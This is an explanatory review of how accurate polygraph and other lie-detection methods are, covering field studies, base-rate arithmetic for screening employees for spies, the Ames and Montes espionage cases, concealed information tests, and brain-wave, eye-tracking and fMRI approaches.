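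The comparison suggests that confessors aren't unusually easy to catch, but it leaves out guilty people who passed the test and were never caught. The Army also interrogated suspects several days before the test and usually didn't test those who admitted the crime, so its confessors may differ from those elsewhere. All three researchers had worked in government polygraph programmes. In a 2003 version of the paper, Krapohl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on confessions may still distort studies with weak controls.

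Two older studies that Krapohl and colleagues describe compared confirmed cases with unconfirmed ones. In 1977 Horvath gave ten police examiners the charts from 112 examinations, half of them confirmed by confessions, and found no difference between their decisions on the confirmed and unconfirmed cases. In 1988 Raskin and colleagues studied 96 US Secret Service cases and found that confirmed guilty suspects had scores about 20% more deceptive than unconfirmed ones. The unconfirmed scores were still far beyond the level needed to fail, so Krapohl and colleagues consider the difference trivial. However, Raskin's unconfirmed "guilty" cases were those where the examiner had decided the person was lying, so they can't be used to estimate how many guilty people the examiners passed.

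In 1991 Patrick and Iacono searched police files in Vancouver for evidence of guilt or innocence that the original polygraph examiners might not have known about. They began with 402 cases and could firmly establish the truth in 89. Scorers who saw only the polygraph charts were right about 98% of the 52 guilty people, but did little better than chance with the 37 innocent people. The original examiners had done much better with the innocent, perhaps because they could draw on more than the charts.

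Honts objected that some of the supposed errors weren't errors. One man denied stealing a diamond ring and failed a polygraph test. He then admitted that his brother had stolen it and that he had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted this as a false positive because he hadn't stolen the ring, while Honts argued that he was still trying to deceive the examiner about the theft. In a smaller study of his own, Honts found much better accuracy with innocent people, and no sign that results were more accurate in cases with stronger proof.

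The argument about the ring applies to other cases too. A test may correctly detect that a suspect is hiding something and still be wrong about the question the police need answered. If a vial goes missing from a laboratory, a worker who took it and a worker who is covering for a friend are both hiding something, but they pose very different problems for the laboratory.

Another approach does not require knowing who is guilty. A 2013 study by Ginton used criminal cases in which two people gave contradictory accounts and both took a polygraph test. Since one of each pair must be lying, a perfect test would always fail one and pass the other. If a test is right about each person with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gives the two people opposite verdicts with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This is 50% for a coin flip and 68% for a test that is right 80% of the time. Researchers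 can therefore estimate a test's accuracy from the share of pairs that receive opposite verdicts.

Ginton estimated that the test correctly classified 94% of liars and 83.5% of truthful people, excluding the 20% of results that were inconclusive. When every examination had to produce a verdict, accuracy fell to 80% for both groups. A later study in China also used paired tests. On Honts and colleagues' scale, Ginton's results score 0.80 and the Chinese results 0.72, close to the average for other field studies.

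Iacono and Ben-Shakhar praised the idea but dismissed the results. Ginton responded in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020), accusing them of relying on speculation and misreading the data. The method depends on the two verdicts being independent. An examiner who knows that the first person failed may expect the second to pass. An examiner who flipped a coin for the first person and always gave the second the opposite verdict would appear perfectly accurate.

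Years ago, the psychologist David Lykken proposed a cleaner way to measure the polygraph's accuracy. The FBI would test suspects as usual but lock the results away and not use them to interrogate anyone. A panel would later establish the truth from all the other evidence and compare it with the charts. Krapohl and colleagues considered this impractical because the FBI was unlikely to set aside one of its tools while it had serious crimes to solve. The National Research Council found no field experiments on polygraph accuracy.

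### Accuracy depends on which mistakes an agency accepts

An agency's choice of threshold can also make the test much worse for innocent people. Honts and colleagues describe a 2016 criminal case in which an FBI supervisor testified that the bureau put great emphasis on not missing liars and almost none on avoiding false positives. Its policy was to treat inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated from government data that 83% of innocent people tested under these rules would face interrogation, which could lead some to confess to crimes they hadn't committed.

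Such a policy may make sense if the test is used only to decide whom to investigate further, but it makes much less sense if police, judges or employers then treat a failed test as strong evidence of guilt. *Lie Detection*, a review of a range of lie-detection methods, concludes that their success rates are all still well below the legal standard of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

### People who try to beat the test

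Nearly all of these accuracy figures come from people with no training in countermeasures. In a series of studies by Honts and others, very brief training in countermeasures substantially reduced the chance that the polygraph would catch guilty volunteers. Most of the later studies in the series also found that examiners were poor at noticing when volunteers tried them.

The National Research Council warned against applying these results directly to real cases. Nearly all the strongest evidence came from one group of researchers, the crimes were staged, and the volunteers had little to gain by succeeding. Countermeasures might work better or worse for a real suspect facing an experienced interrogator. The committee also found no public research on people with long training and a strong motive, such as foreign intelligence agents. It asked for classified studies, but officials said none existed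 at the classification level its members could access.

Innocent people try countermeasures too, because they don't trust the test. But some attempts make them look more deceptive, and several agencies treat a suspected attempt as seriously as a failed test.

Honts and colleagues agree that people can manipulate the polygraph, but point out that they can also manipulate IQ and personality tests when they have something to gain. They describe the evidence on how often people do this in real polygraph examinations as anecdotal. Grubin says in the CREST debate that examiners in the British programme for sex offenders see signs of possible countermeasures in about 5% of cases, and that attempts appear to be much more common among terrorist offenders. Vrij worries that people who take the test repeatedly will learn how to beat it. The 5% figure can't settle that disagreement, because it includes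 only the attempts that examiners noticed.

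## What happens when many people are screened for a rare offence?

When an agency screens thousands of employees to find a handful of spies, false alarms far outnumber the spies caught. A threshold that catches most of the spies also fails about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. Changing the threshold to spare loyal employees lets most of the spies pass. The same problem would arise even if the polygraph were more accurate than studies of specific events suggest, and it is probably less accurate in screening, where the questions are vaguer.

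### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council worked through the case of an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which its committee considered too generous for real polygraph testing, and compared two thresholds:

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
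| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the suspicious threshold, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them are spies. Nobody can tell from the charts which 8 they are, so the agency has to investigate everyone who failed or damage the careers of innocent people. At the friendly threshold, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their access to secrets. The test then classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but the agency would be right about 99.9% if it skipped the test and trusted everyone.

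A less accurate test would fail more loyal employees to catch the same 8 spies. A test with an accuracy index of 0.86, the median for laboratory studies, would fail roughly 2,500, assuming that the scores of spies and loyal employees form bell curves of equal width.

### Why a failed test means less when spies are rare

These results follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

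odds of guilt after a failed test = odds before the test × sensitivity ÷ false positive rate

The odds compare the number of guilty people with the number of innocent people, here 10 to 9,990. At the suspicious threshold the sensitivity is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.16, so a failed test multiplies the odds by five:

10/9,990 × 0.80/0.16 ≈ 1/200

A failed test is therefore real evidence against an employee, but the odds were so low to begin with that they remain low. The same test gives very different results in groups with more guilty people:

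| Guilty people per 10,000 tested | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is guilty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,440 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |

If 1 in 10 people is guilty, the odds of guilt are 1 to 9 before the test and 5 to 9 after a failed test. The lower half of this table applies to police who test only serious suspects. For agencies that screen for spies, guilt is as rare as in the top row or rarer. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per guilty person far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

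Nobody knows the base rate of spying, but the committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Some groups have base rates between those of ordinary employees and criminal suspects. For example, a sizeable proportion of the hundreds of people US forces detained in Afghanistan in late 2001 may have belonged to al-Qaeda.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the test catches 80% of them, or 8. For a person who fails to be as likely guilty as innocent, only about 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees could fail too. The false positive rate would have to fall from 16% to 0.08%. If scores follow a bell curve, that requires an accuracy index of about 0.998.

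### Choosing which mistake to make

In practice, agencies seem to choose thresholds that let most people pass. The US Department of Defense reported in 2001 that only 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, or 3%, had produced significant reactions or substantive information. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen had spied for Moscow, it tested about 700 of its staff. Its director said that fewer than 1% still had unresolved results, though more may have reacted at first and then explained themselves.

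A test that fails so few loyal employees also misses most spies. With an accuracy index of 0.86 and bell-shaped scores, a test that fails 3% of loyal employees catches about 36% of spies, and one that fails 1% catches about 21%.

Passing at a friendly threshold is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. In the imaginary agency, 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy, compared with about 1 in 1,245 of those who pass. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion. It warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

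How many people the threshold should flag depends on the job. Turning away an applicant usually does an agency less harm than losing a trained scientist, and turning away a nuclear physicist harms both sides more than turning away a baggage screener. A threshold that flags more people makes more sense where false alarms do little harm or a spy could do enormous damage. The weapons laboratories' scientists are hard to replace, but a spy among them could also do great harm. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph offered the laboratories no acceptable choice of threshold.

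Testing fewer people also reduces the number of false alarms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. With a false positive rate of 16%, this cut would reduce false alarms from over 3,200 to 400 or fewer. But each loyal employee still tested is as likely to fail as before. A failed test becomes stronger evidence only if spies make up a larger share of the smaller group.

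### When does a second test help?

An agency could retest everyone who fails and clear anyone who passes the second time. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, another failure multiplies the odds of guilt by five again. The imaginary agency would get these results on average:

| Failed tests in a row | Spies still under suspicion | Loyal employees still under suspicion |
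|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 1,598 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 256 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 41 |

After three failed tests, the odds that a person is a spy have risen to 1 to 8. But about half of the spies have escaped, because a spy needs to pass only one test.

The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that a loyal employee who failed the first is no more likely than any other loyal employee to fail the second. This is doubtful when both tests are polygraphs. Someone who reacted on the first test because the word "espionage" is frightening, or because of a careless phone call years ago, will have the same reason to react on the second.

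If loyal employees who have failed once have a 60% chance of failing again, while spies still have an 80% chance, a second failure multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by only 1.33. About 6 spies and 959 loyal employees would fail both tests. If the same people fail every time, the second test adds no information. A second examiner can help by scoring the chart without knowing the first verdict, but can't correct an error that comes from the employee's own reaction.

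An agency might instead investigate anyone who fails even once. This catches more spies but also produces more false alarms. With a false positive rate of 16% and independent errors, a loyal employee who takes the test six times in a career has a 65% chance of failing at least once. With the friendly threshold, a spy who takes it three times still has about an even chance of passing every time. The National Research Council estimated that three tests like the FBI's, spread over Hanssen's 15 years of spying, would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

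### Why can doctors screen with imperfect tests?

Doctors face the same arithmetic when they screen for cancer. Most people with a worrying result from a mammogram or a blood test for prostate cancer don't have the disease. The first test is still useful because a doctor can follow it with a biopsy, which is more invasive and expensive but more accurate. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, so it doesn't simply repeat the first test's errors.

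The National Research Council found no comparable follow-up test for the polygraph. Investigators can examine an employee's bank records, travel and contacts, but this is slow and costly, and finding nothing may mean only that a spy has been careful. The committee recommended that agencies that insist on polygraph screening treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as sufficient grounds for action against an employee.

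In principle, an agency could also use another test first, so that the polygraph examiner sees a smaller group with a higher share of spies. The committee found no serious research on such combinations, and no study that measured whether the polygraph improves on what background checks and interviews already reveal.

### Spies who passed

In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the KGB the names of Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States. Ten of them were executed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how Ames passed the polygraph twice while spying.

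In May 1986 Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that his work involved recruiting foreigners, and that he was worried someone might try to recruit him in Rome, his next posting. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and described him as "bright" and "direct".

In April 1991 Ames reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped after several hours, and four days later a different examiner tested Ames and passed him. Ames's reactions were much weaker overall in the second session, and he later said that passing in 1986 had made him more confident. Both facts are reasons to doubt that a retest works like a fresh test.

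It isn't clear whether the charts or the examiners were at fault. The FBI reviewed the 1986 charts in 1993 and saw signs of deception that nobody had resolved, but by then it was already investigating Ames as a spy. Several current and former examiners, who by then knew he was guilty, argued instead that their colleagues had been too friendly, so Ames wasn't afraid enough for the charts to mean anything.

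The 1991 result helped delay the investigation of Ames. A colleague had reported in 1989 that he was living beyond his means, and an investigator found that he had bought a $540,000 house with no record of a mortgage. The first examiner in 1991 wrote, "I am not 100% convinced because of the money situation." But Ames then passed, and a report from Colombia seemed to support his story that his wife's family was rich. Investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn. When they returned to his finances in 1992, they matched large bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

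Ordinary detective work had also narrowed the search. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had known about the betrayed operations, and chose 29 of them, including Ames, for priority attention. If exactly one of the 29 was a spy, each had, on average, a 3% chance of being the spy. Failing the imaginary agency's test at its suspicious threshold would raise that chance to 15%, compared with 0.5% for a randomly picked employee who failed. Passing would lower it to just under 1%, still too high to justify ignoring someone's unexplained wealth.

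Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 16 years until her arrest in 2001. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that she beat the polygraph. The agency kept polygraph charts for only 90 days, so hers were probably gone long before anyone had a reason to re-examine them. The inspector general recommended keeping such charts for at least 35 years and regularly training examiners to detect countermeasures.

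### Employees who failed

Many loyal employees may fail polygraph tests, though their cases seldom become well known. A 2002 commission on FBI security found that the CIA had once accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The National Research Council recounts that the officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, with what the commission called "a devastating effect on morale". If spies were anywhere near as rare at the CIA as in the imaginary agency, nearly all of these officers were loyal.

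False alarms can also help real spies by using up investigators' time. In 1988 the CIA began investigating another officer in the division where Ames had worked. This officer had often struggled with routine polygraphs and had made damaging admissions during them, though none about security. A colleague had also reported that the officer was spending too much. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the case was unrelated to the betrayed operations. The CIA still took away the officer's access to sensitive operations. The inquiry lasted a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the betrayals, while Ames went on spying.

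### Why the cases don't give an error rate

The cases of Ames and Montes show that spies can pass the test, but not how often they do. Calculating the share who pass would require knowing how many spies have taken it, including those who have never been caught.

The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Imagine that 100 spies take a polygraph, and 80 fail and lose their jobs before they do much harm. The other 20 keep spying, and some become notorious. Every notorious spy will have passed the test, even though it caught 80% of the spies who took it. Other spies never take a polygraph. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General named four who feared the test so much that they would not have applied for a job that required it.

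Counting the innocent employees who failed the test is no easier. The CIA's several hundred unresolved cases may not all be false positives, because an officer could be guilty even if investigators find nothing.

Some cases are neither hits nor misses in detecting espionage. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, a trainee bound for Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination. He apparently hadn't yet betrayed anyone. Howard grew bitter, and is believed to have begun betraying CIA operations to the KGB in 1985. The examination exposed an unsuitable officer, but the dismissal may have helped turn him into a spy.

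In 2003, the National Research Council found that no federal agency using the polygraph for screening was collecting its data in a form that could show how accurate the tests were.

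## Can a test for hidden knowledge do better?

A concealed information test protects innocent people better than the usual polygraph test if investigators know several details of the crime that only a participant would recognise. But it misses many guilty people in real cases, and it is of little use with no known crime to ask about. Most police forces hardly use it, though it is the only polygraph test that police in Japan use.

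### Building the questions

Suppose the thief forced the laboratory freezer open with a screwdriver, carried the vial out in a lunch box and dropped a glove on the stairs. The police know this and have told nobody. They could ask a suspect questions like these:

| Question | Options | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the thief use to open the freezer? | Crowbar, drill, screwdriver, hammer, chisel | Screwdriver |
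| What did the thief carry the vial in? | Flask, lunch box, handbag, envelope, toolbox | Lunch box |
| What did the thief drop? | Scarf, pen, key ring, glove, umbrella | Glove |

The options must seem equally likely to someone who knows nothing about the theft, which the police can check by trying the questions on outsiders. The true answers must also be details the thief noticed and still remembers.

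*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) describes how Japanese examiners run the test. The examiner first asks what the suspect knows about the crime, and drops any question whose answer the suspect admits to knowing. The examiner also shows the suspect every option in advance and asks whether any of them worries the suspect for a reason unrelated to the crime. Someone who has just bought a watch, for example, might react to the word "watch" in a question about stolen jewellery. After a practice round with playing cards, the examiner presents the options 20 to 30 seconds apart, usually going through each list three to five times in different orders.

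A person who recognises the true answer typically sweats more, breathes less and has a slower pulse. Psychologists call this an orienting response, a reaction to anything personally significant. According to *Trial by Polygraph* (Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and Kremnitzer, 2002), it appears even when people give no answer.

David Lykken proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1959. A question scores two points if the true answer draws the largest reaction, one point if it draws the second largest, and zero otherwise. The examiner adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off.

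### How often would an innocent person fail by chance?

A simpler rule makes the chance calculation easy to follow. Say there are six questions with five options each, and a suspect fails by reacting most strongly to the true answer on at least four of them. An innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of doing so on each question. The chance of failing is the sum of three probabilities:

| True answers that draw the strongest reaction | Calculation | Probability |
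|---:|---|---:|
| 4 | 15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² | 1.54% |
| 5 | 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 | 0.15% |
| 6 | 0.2⁶ | 0.01% |
| At least 4 | | 1.70% |

The 15 is the number of ways to pick four questions out of six, and the 6 is the number of ways to pick five.

The 1.7% figure assumes that no detail has leaked and that all the options seem equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the answer. Carmel, Dayan and colleagues (2003) name both assumptions in *Estimating the Validity of the Guilty Knowledge Test From Simulated Experiments*. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, meaning that a lucky hit on one doesn't make a hit on another more likely.

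Leaks do the most damage. If an innocent person who has learned a detail always reacts most to it, the risk of failing the same test rises quickly:

| Details the innocent person has learned | Chance of failing |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 or more | 100% |

Innocent people can learn details of a crime from the news, gossip or police questioning. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes two experiments in which researchers could not tell informed innocent people from guilty ones when they tested both groups straight away. Delaying the test helped because the innocent people forgot more of the details. Researchers have also tried asking about actions ("Did you open the freezer with a screwdriver?") so that an informed but innocent person can truthfully say no. In one experiment this reduced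 the false alarm rate among informed innocent people, but only to 50%, and a later experiment found no benefit.

The police could also leak a detail on purpose, or hint at the right answer during the test. *Trial by Polygraph*, by Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, describes leakage as the most serious obstacle to using the test in court. An examiner who doesn't know the right answers can't give them away, but the suspect may already have heard them from a detective.

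### Accuracy in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, the test rarely flags innocent people. One review that Matsuda and colleagues cite found an average false positive rate of 4.1%, though the test missed 19.4% of people who had the hidden knowledge. A later meta-analysis found an accuracy index of 0.85 for skin conductance, 0.77 for breathing and 0.74 for heart rate. By that index, skin conductance alone does about as well as the comparison question test did in the experiments that the National Research Council reviewed. Combining several measures does better, with an index of 0.92 in one set of Japanese experiments.

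Most of these experiments used conditions that favored the test. The volunteers usually received a list of the relevant details and took the test minutes after the mock crime. Carmel and colleagues had 84 students steal a CD-ROM from an office. Half of them knew in advance which details to notice. The others knew only whose office to enter and what to take, and had five minutes before the occupant was due back. The test caught 76% of the students who had been told which details to notice, but only 52% of the others. Waiting a week before the test made no significant difference.

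The test's typical error is failing to catch a guilty person, because forgetting or never noticing details of the crime protects the guilty without putting the innocent at greater risk. In the six-question example, if a guilty person reacts most to the true answer 80% of the time, the test will catch that person 90% of the time. If the same person never noticed two of the six details, and so reacts to them only by chance, the test will catch them 56% of the time.

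The volunteers have also mostly been young. Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, tested 28 healthy Japanese people aged 62 to 80 on a playing card they had memorised. Breathing measurements did no better than guessing. Skin conductance still worked, with an index of 0.75, but that result excludes nine of the 28, who showed no skin reaction in at least one part of the experiment.

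Countermeasures work against this test too. Ben-Shakhar reports that purely mental ones, which an examiner can't see, made skin conductance much less useful in two experiments but had no effect on breathing. Examiners therefore have a good reason to record both.

### What happens in real investigations?

By 2012 Ben-Shakhar could find only two published field studies of the test's accuracy, both based on Israeli police cases. In the earlier one, which Eitan Elaad published in 1990, the test used only the skin measure. It caught just 42% of guilty suspects and wrongly flagged 2% of innocent ones. (Some later reviews, including Ben-Shakhar's, mistakenly give 42% as the share of guilty suspects it missed.) When Elaad and two colleagues added a breathing measure in a 1992 study, the test caught about three quarters of guilty suspects and wrongly flagged about 5% of innocent ones.

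The low false positive rates suggest that few details had leaked in these cases. The misses may be partly due to how the police gave the test. They asked an average of about two questions, so a suspect who had forgotten one detail had only one left to react to. They also gave the test immediately after a comparison question test, when repetition may already have weakened suspects' reactions. These are reasonable explanations for the misses, but the same problems can arise when a busy police force uses the method.

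Japanese practice comes closer to what researchers recommend. About 100 examiners, who work in police forensic laboratories and are not investigators, handle some 5,000 cases a year. They typically ask four to seven questions and record skin conductance, heart rate, breathing and the pulse in a finger. They advise detectives to request the test before details of the crime spread.

Even so, the evidence from Japanese cases is thin. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012), in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, describe an analysis of 113 questions put to 38 people who, as later investigation confirmed, did recognise the true answers. The researchers checked each measure separately, using a lenient statistical cut-off:

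| Measure | Questions on which it detected recognition |
|---|---:|
| Skin conductance | 52.5% |
| Heart rate | 49.5% |
| Breathing | 38.1% |
| Finger pulse | 26.2% |

In practice, examiners combine the four measures, which should improve on these figures. But everyone in the analysis had the knowledge, so it can't show how often the test flags innocent people.

The best evidence on the examiners' own judgement comes from an experiment in which 36 of them judged the charts of 152 people, 80 of whom had stolen a ring in a mock crime. They reached no conclusion in about 20% of cases. In the rest, they correctly identified 86% of the thieves and cleared 94.5% of the others. This is a good result for a test that asked only one question, repeated five times.

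Japanese examiners report which details of a crime the person seems to recognise, and leave it to detectives to judge whether that person is guilty. For example, someone who knows when and where a theft happened, but not where the stolen goods had been kept, may only have driven the getaway car.

Examiners also use a "searching" version when they don't know the answer. If a woman is missing, an examiner might name five cities and see whether one draws a stronger reaction than the others. This is harder, because any of the options could produce a large reaction by chance. When Matsuda and colleagues reanalysed the ring experiment as if nobody knew what had been stolen, a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms left 55% of cases inconclusive and detected only 64% of the thieves among the rest. Detectives may still find such a result useful, since they can search the city that drew the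 strongest reaction.

Other countries probably use the test less than Japan partly because suitable cases are limited and partly out of habit. One American analyst estimated that the FBI could have used it in only about 13% of its polygraph cases, assuming that each test needed at least four questions. Japanese examiners also say that it can be hard to find enough unpublicised details, which is one reason they rely on searching tests. Ben-Shakhar finds the 13% estimate hard to reconcile with Japan's 5,000 cases and puts more weight on habit, noting that only 5 of 20 certified American polygraph schools formally taught the method.

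### Looking for recognition in brain waves

Another version of the test replaces the polygraph's sensors with electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes pick up the P300, a brief change in voltage that occurs about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. The person being tested watches words or pictures on a screen, most of them irrelevant and a few showing details of the crime. A larger P300 after the crime details suggests that the person recognises them.

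Sweating takes many seconds to die down, whereas a P300 is over in less than a second. The examiner can therefore show an item about every two seconds, which leaves the person little time for mental tricks between items.

In the laboratory, the P300 brain response detects hidden knowledge better than any of the polygraph's measures. In a meta-analysis that Ben-Shakhar describes, the average P300 score of people with hidden knowledge was 2.55 standard deviations above that of people without it, compared with 1.73 for skin conductance and 0.88 for heart rate. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a gap of 2.55 corresponds to an accuracy index of 0.96. The response may also last. Carmel and colleagues mention a Japanese experiment that correctly identified nine mock criminals immediately and a month later, and all five of those retested after a year.

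However, 80% of the P300 studies in that meta-analysis came from one laboratory, run by the psychologist J. Peter Rosenfeld. People also learned to beat early versions of the test. Rosenfeld's group then designed a new procedure that resisted countermeasures in its own experiments, and Ben-Shakhar calls for other laboratories to repeat those experiments.

The boldest claims concern brain fingerprinting, a commercialised P300 method. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, a paper from the method's developers, reports no errors in detecting people's knowledge of real events in their lives, including some major crimes. But the people tested faced no substantial consequences whatever the result, so they had little reason to resist. Measuring brain waves also doesn't solve the problem of leaks, because an innocent person who has read about the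 screwdriver will recognise it too.

### Eye tracking against the polygraph

People also look differently at things they recognise, and a camera can record this without physical contact. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) compared an eye-tracking test with a polygraph test on 39 people, who each took both in random order. Twenty of them had sneaked into a lecturer's office in Krakow and copied exam questions from a laptop. The other 19 had waited.

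| | Eye tracking | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the crime | 7 | 4 |
| Presentation | Four pictures at once | One picture at a time |
| What decided the result | An algorithm using gaze and pupil size | Skin conductance only |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| People left out | 0 | 5 |
| Guilty people identified | 18 of 20 | 15 of 17 |
| Innocent people cleared | 19 of 19 | 15 of 17 |
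| Total correct | 37 of 39 (95%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Even if it had been, it would not show that eye tracking works better than measuring sweat, because the eye-tracking test had nearly twice as many questions and presented them differently. With only four questions, the polygraph test's scoring rule was also fairly lenient. A person who knows nothing has about a 10% chance of reaching its cut-off of five points out of eight, so two false alarms among 17 innocent people is about what we would expect by chance.

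The polygraph's clearest disadvantage was that five people were left out because their charts showed deep breathing or hand movements, which the examiner took for countermeasures. Counting these five cases as failures of the test would lower its score to 30 of 39, or 77%.

The eye-tracking figure is probably too high because the researchers tried three algorithms with many different settings and highlighted the most successful. The other two classified only 64% and 74% of people correctly from the same eye movements. The researchers avoided one common mistake by testing the algorithm on people it had not learned from, but an algorithm chosen because it did best on 39 people may well do worse on others.

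Celniak and colleagues consider resistance to countermeasures a crucial advantage of eye tracking, but call for further tests of that resistance. Three months later, an experiment with 75 students in Belgrade gave reason to doubt it (Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues, 2026, *Looking to Deceive*). Some students had committed a mock theft and were trying to hide it, some had only read about its details and had nothing to hide, and some knew no details. The informed but innocent students stood out clearly, while the thieves were barely distinguishable from the students who knew no details. In a real case, such a test could incriminate a witness and clear the culprit.

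Nobody coached the thieves in either experiment on how to avoid detection, so coaching doesn't explain why the results differ. The 95% result is promising, but it comes from one small experiment, and the difference is still unexplained.

### Why the test rarely suits screening

Celniak and colleagues suggest that eye tracking could eventually help with border control and personnel selection. But their test depended on knowing seven details of a particular theft. A border guard screening travellers has no such details to ask about, and neither does an agency checking its staff for possible spies.

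In the imaginary agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a concealed information test with the average laboratory error rates would catch about 8 spies, as the polygraph did at its suspicious threshold, but fail only about 410 loyal employees instead of 1,598. But the agency can't write the questions, and that is a bigger obstacle than the rarity of spies. Even a searching test, which doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, needs a short list of possibilities that includes it.

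Even after an agency discovers a betrayal, it may not have the kind of detail the test needs. The investigators hunting for Aldrich Ames knew which operations someone had betrayed, but so did all 198 employees on their list. A useful question would have been about something only the spy knew, such as where he met his Soviet contact, but the investigators had not yet discovered that.

Recognition also has innocent explanations. Matsuda and colleagues report that lawyers and judges in Japanese trials often ask whether the defendant could have picked up a detail from rumours or police questioning, guessed it, or reacted to it for some personal reason. A worker who recognises the screwdriver may be the thief, or may have walked past the freezer that night and been too frightened to say so.

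## Do brain scans, voice analysis or behaviour screening do better?

Nobody has shown that any of these methods works better than the polygraph in real use. Two leading voice analysis programs did no better than chance in an Oklahoma jail, and the US government spent about $900 million watching airport passengers for suspicious behaviour without good evidence that this worked. The methods are still attractive because, unlike a concealed information test, they don't require secret details of a known crime, so in principle an examiner could use them on someone who has only planned a crime.

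### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where the brain is working harder. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes the usual theory that a liar has to hold back the truth, which is the natural answer, and that the conflict between the two answers should show up in the scan.

*Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier studies had found differences in brain activity between groups of deceptive and honest answers. But a difference between averages may be of little use for judging one person. Suppose activity in some region is half a standard deviation higher, on average, when people lie. With 100 liars and 100 truthful people, the difference would be statistically clear. But if each group's scores form a bell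 curve of the same width, a cutoff midway between the two averages would classify only 60% of people correctly.

The theory may also fit some liars better than others. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* describes an experiment that measured blood oxygen in the brains of 32 people by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Activity in regions involved in holding back a response identified people who lied infrequently, but not those who lied often.

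Brain scans may detect something that accompanies lying rather than lying itself. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested this by scanning 33 young adults during two games. In both, the participant saw two ways to divide money with another player, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for the other player, or the reverse. The other player chose between them without seeing the amounts, and so depended on the participant's message.

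In the deception game, participants sent a message that was either true or false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, participants only stated a preference ("I prefer that you choose option A"), so they could be selfish without lying. The researchers trained a program on 32 people's scans from the deception game, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this until they had tested everyone.

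| What the program had to tell apart | Averaged scans: correct | Single choices: accuracy index |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lies and honest messages | 78.8% | 0.566 |
| Selfish and generous requests, none of them lies | 69.7% | 0.554 |

The difference between the two rows is not statistically significant. A program trained to recognise lies was about as good at recognising selfishness, and it did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from selfish requests. *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* (Kim and Kim, 2021) studied lies that benefit both the liar and the other person. It found that patterns of activity near the front of the brain reflected how selfish the liar's reasons were.

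The 78.8% figure also makes the program look more useful than it would be in an interrogation. For each person, the researchers averaged all the scans of lies into one image and all the scans of honest messages into another, which they could do only because they already knew which messages were lies. The program then had to pick out the image of lies. The right-hand column is closer to an interrogation, where the interrogator wants to know whether one particular answer is true. An index of 0.566 corresponds to about 55% correct at a balanced threshold, much like the 54% that people manage without instruments.

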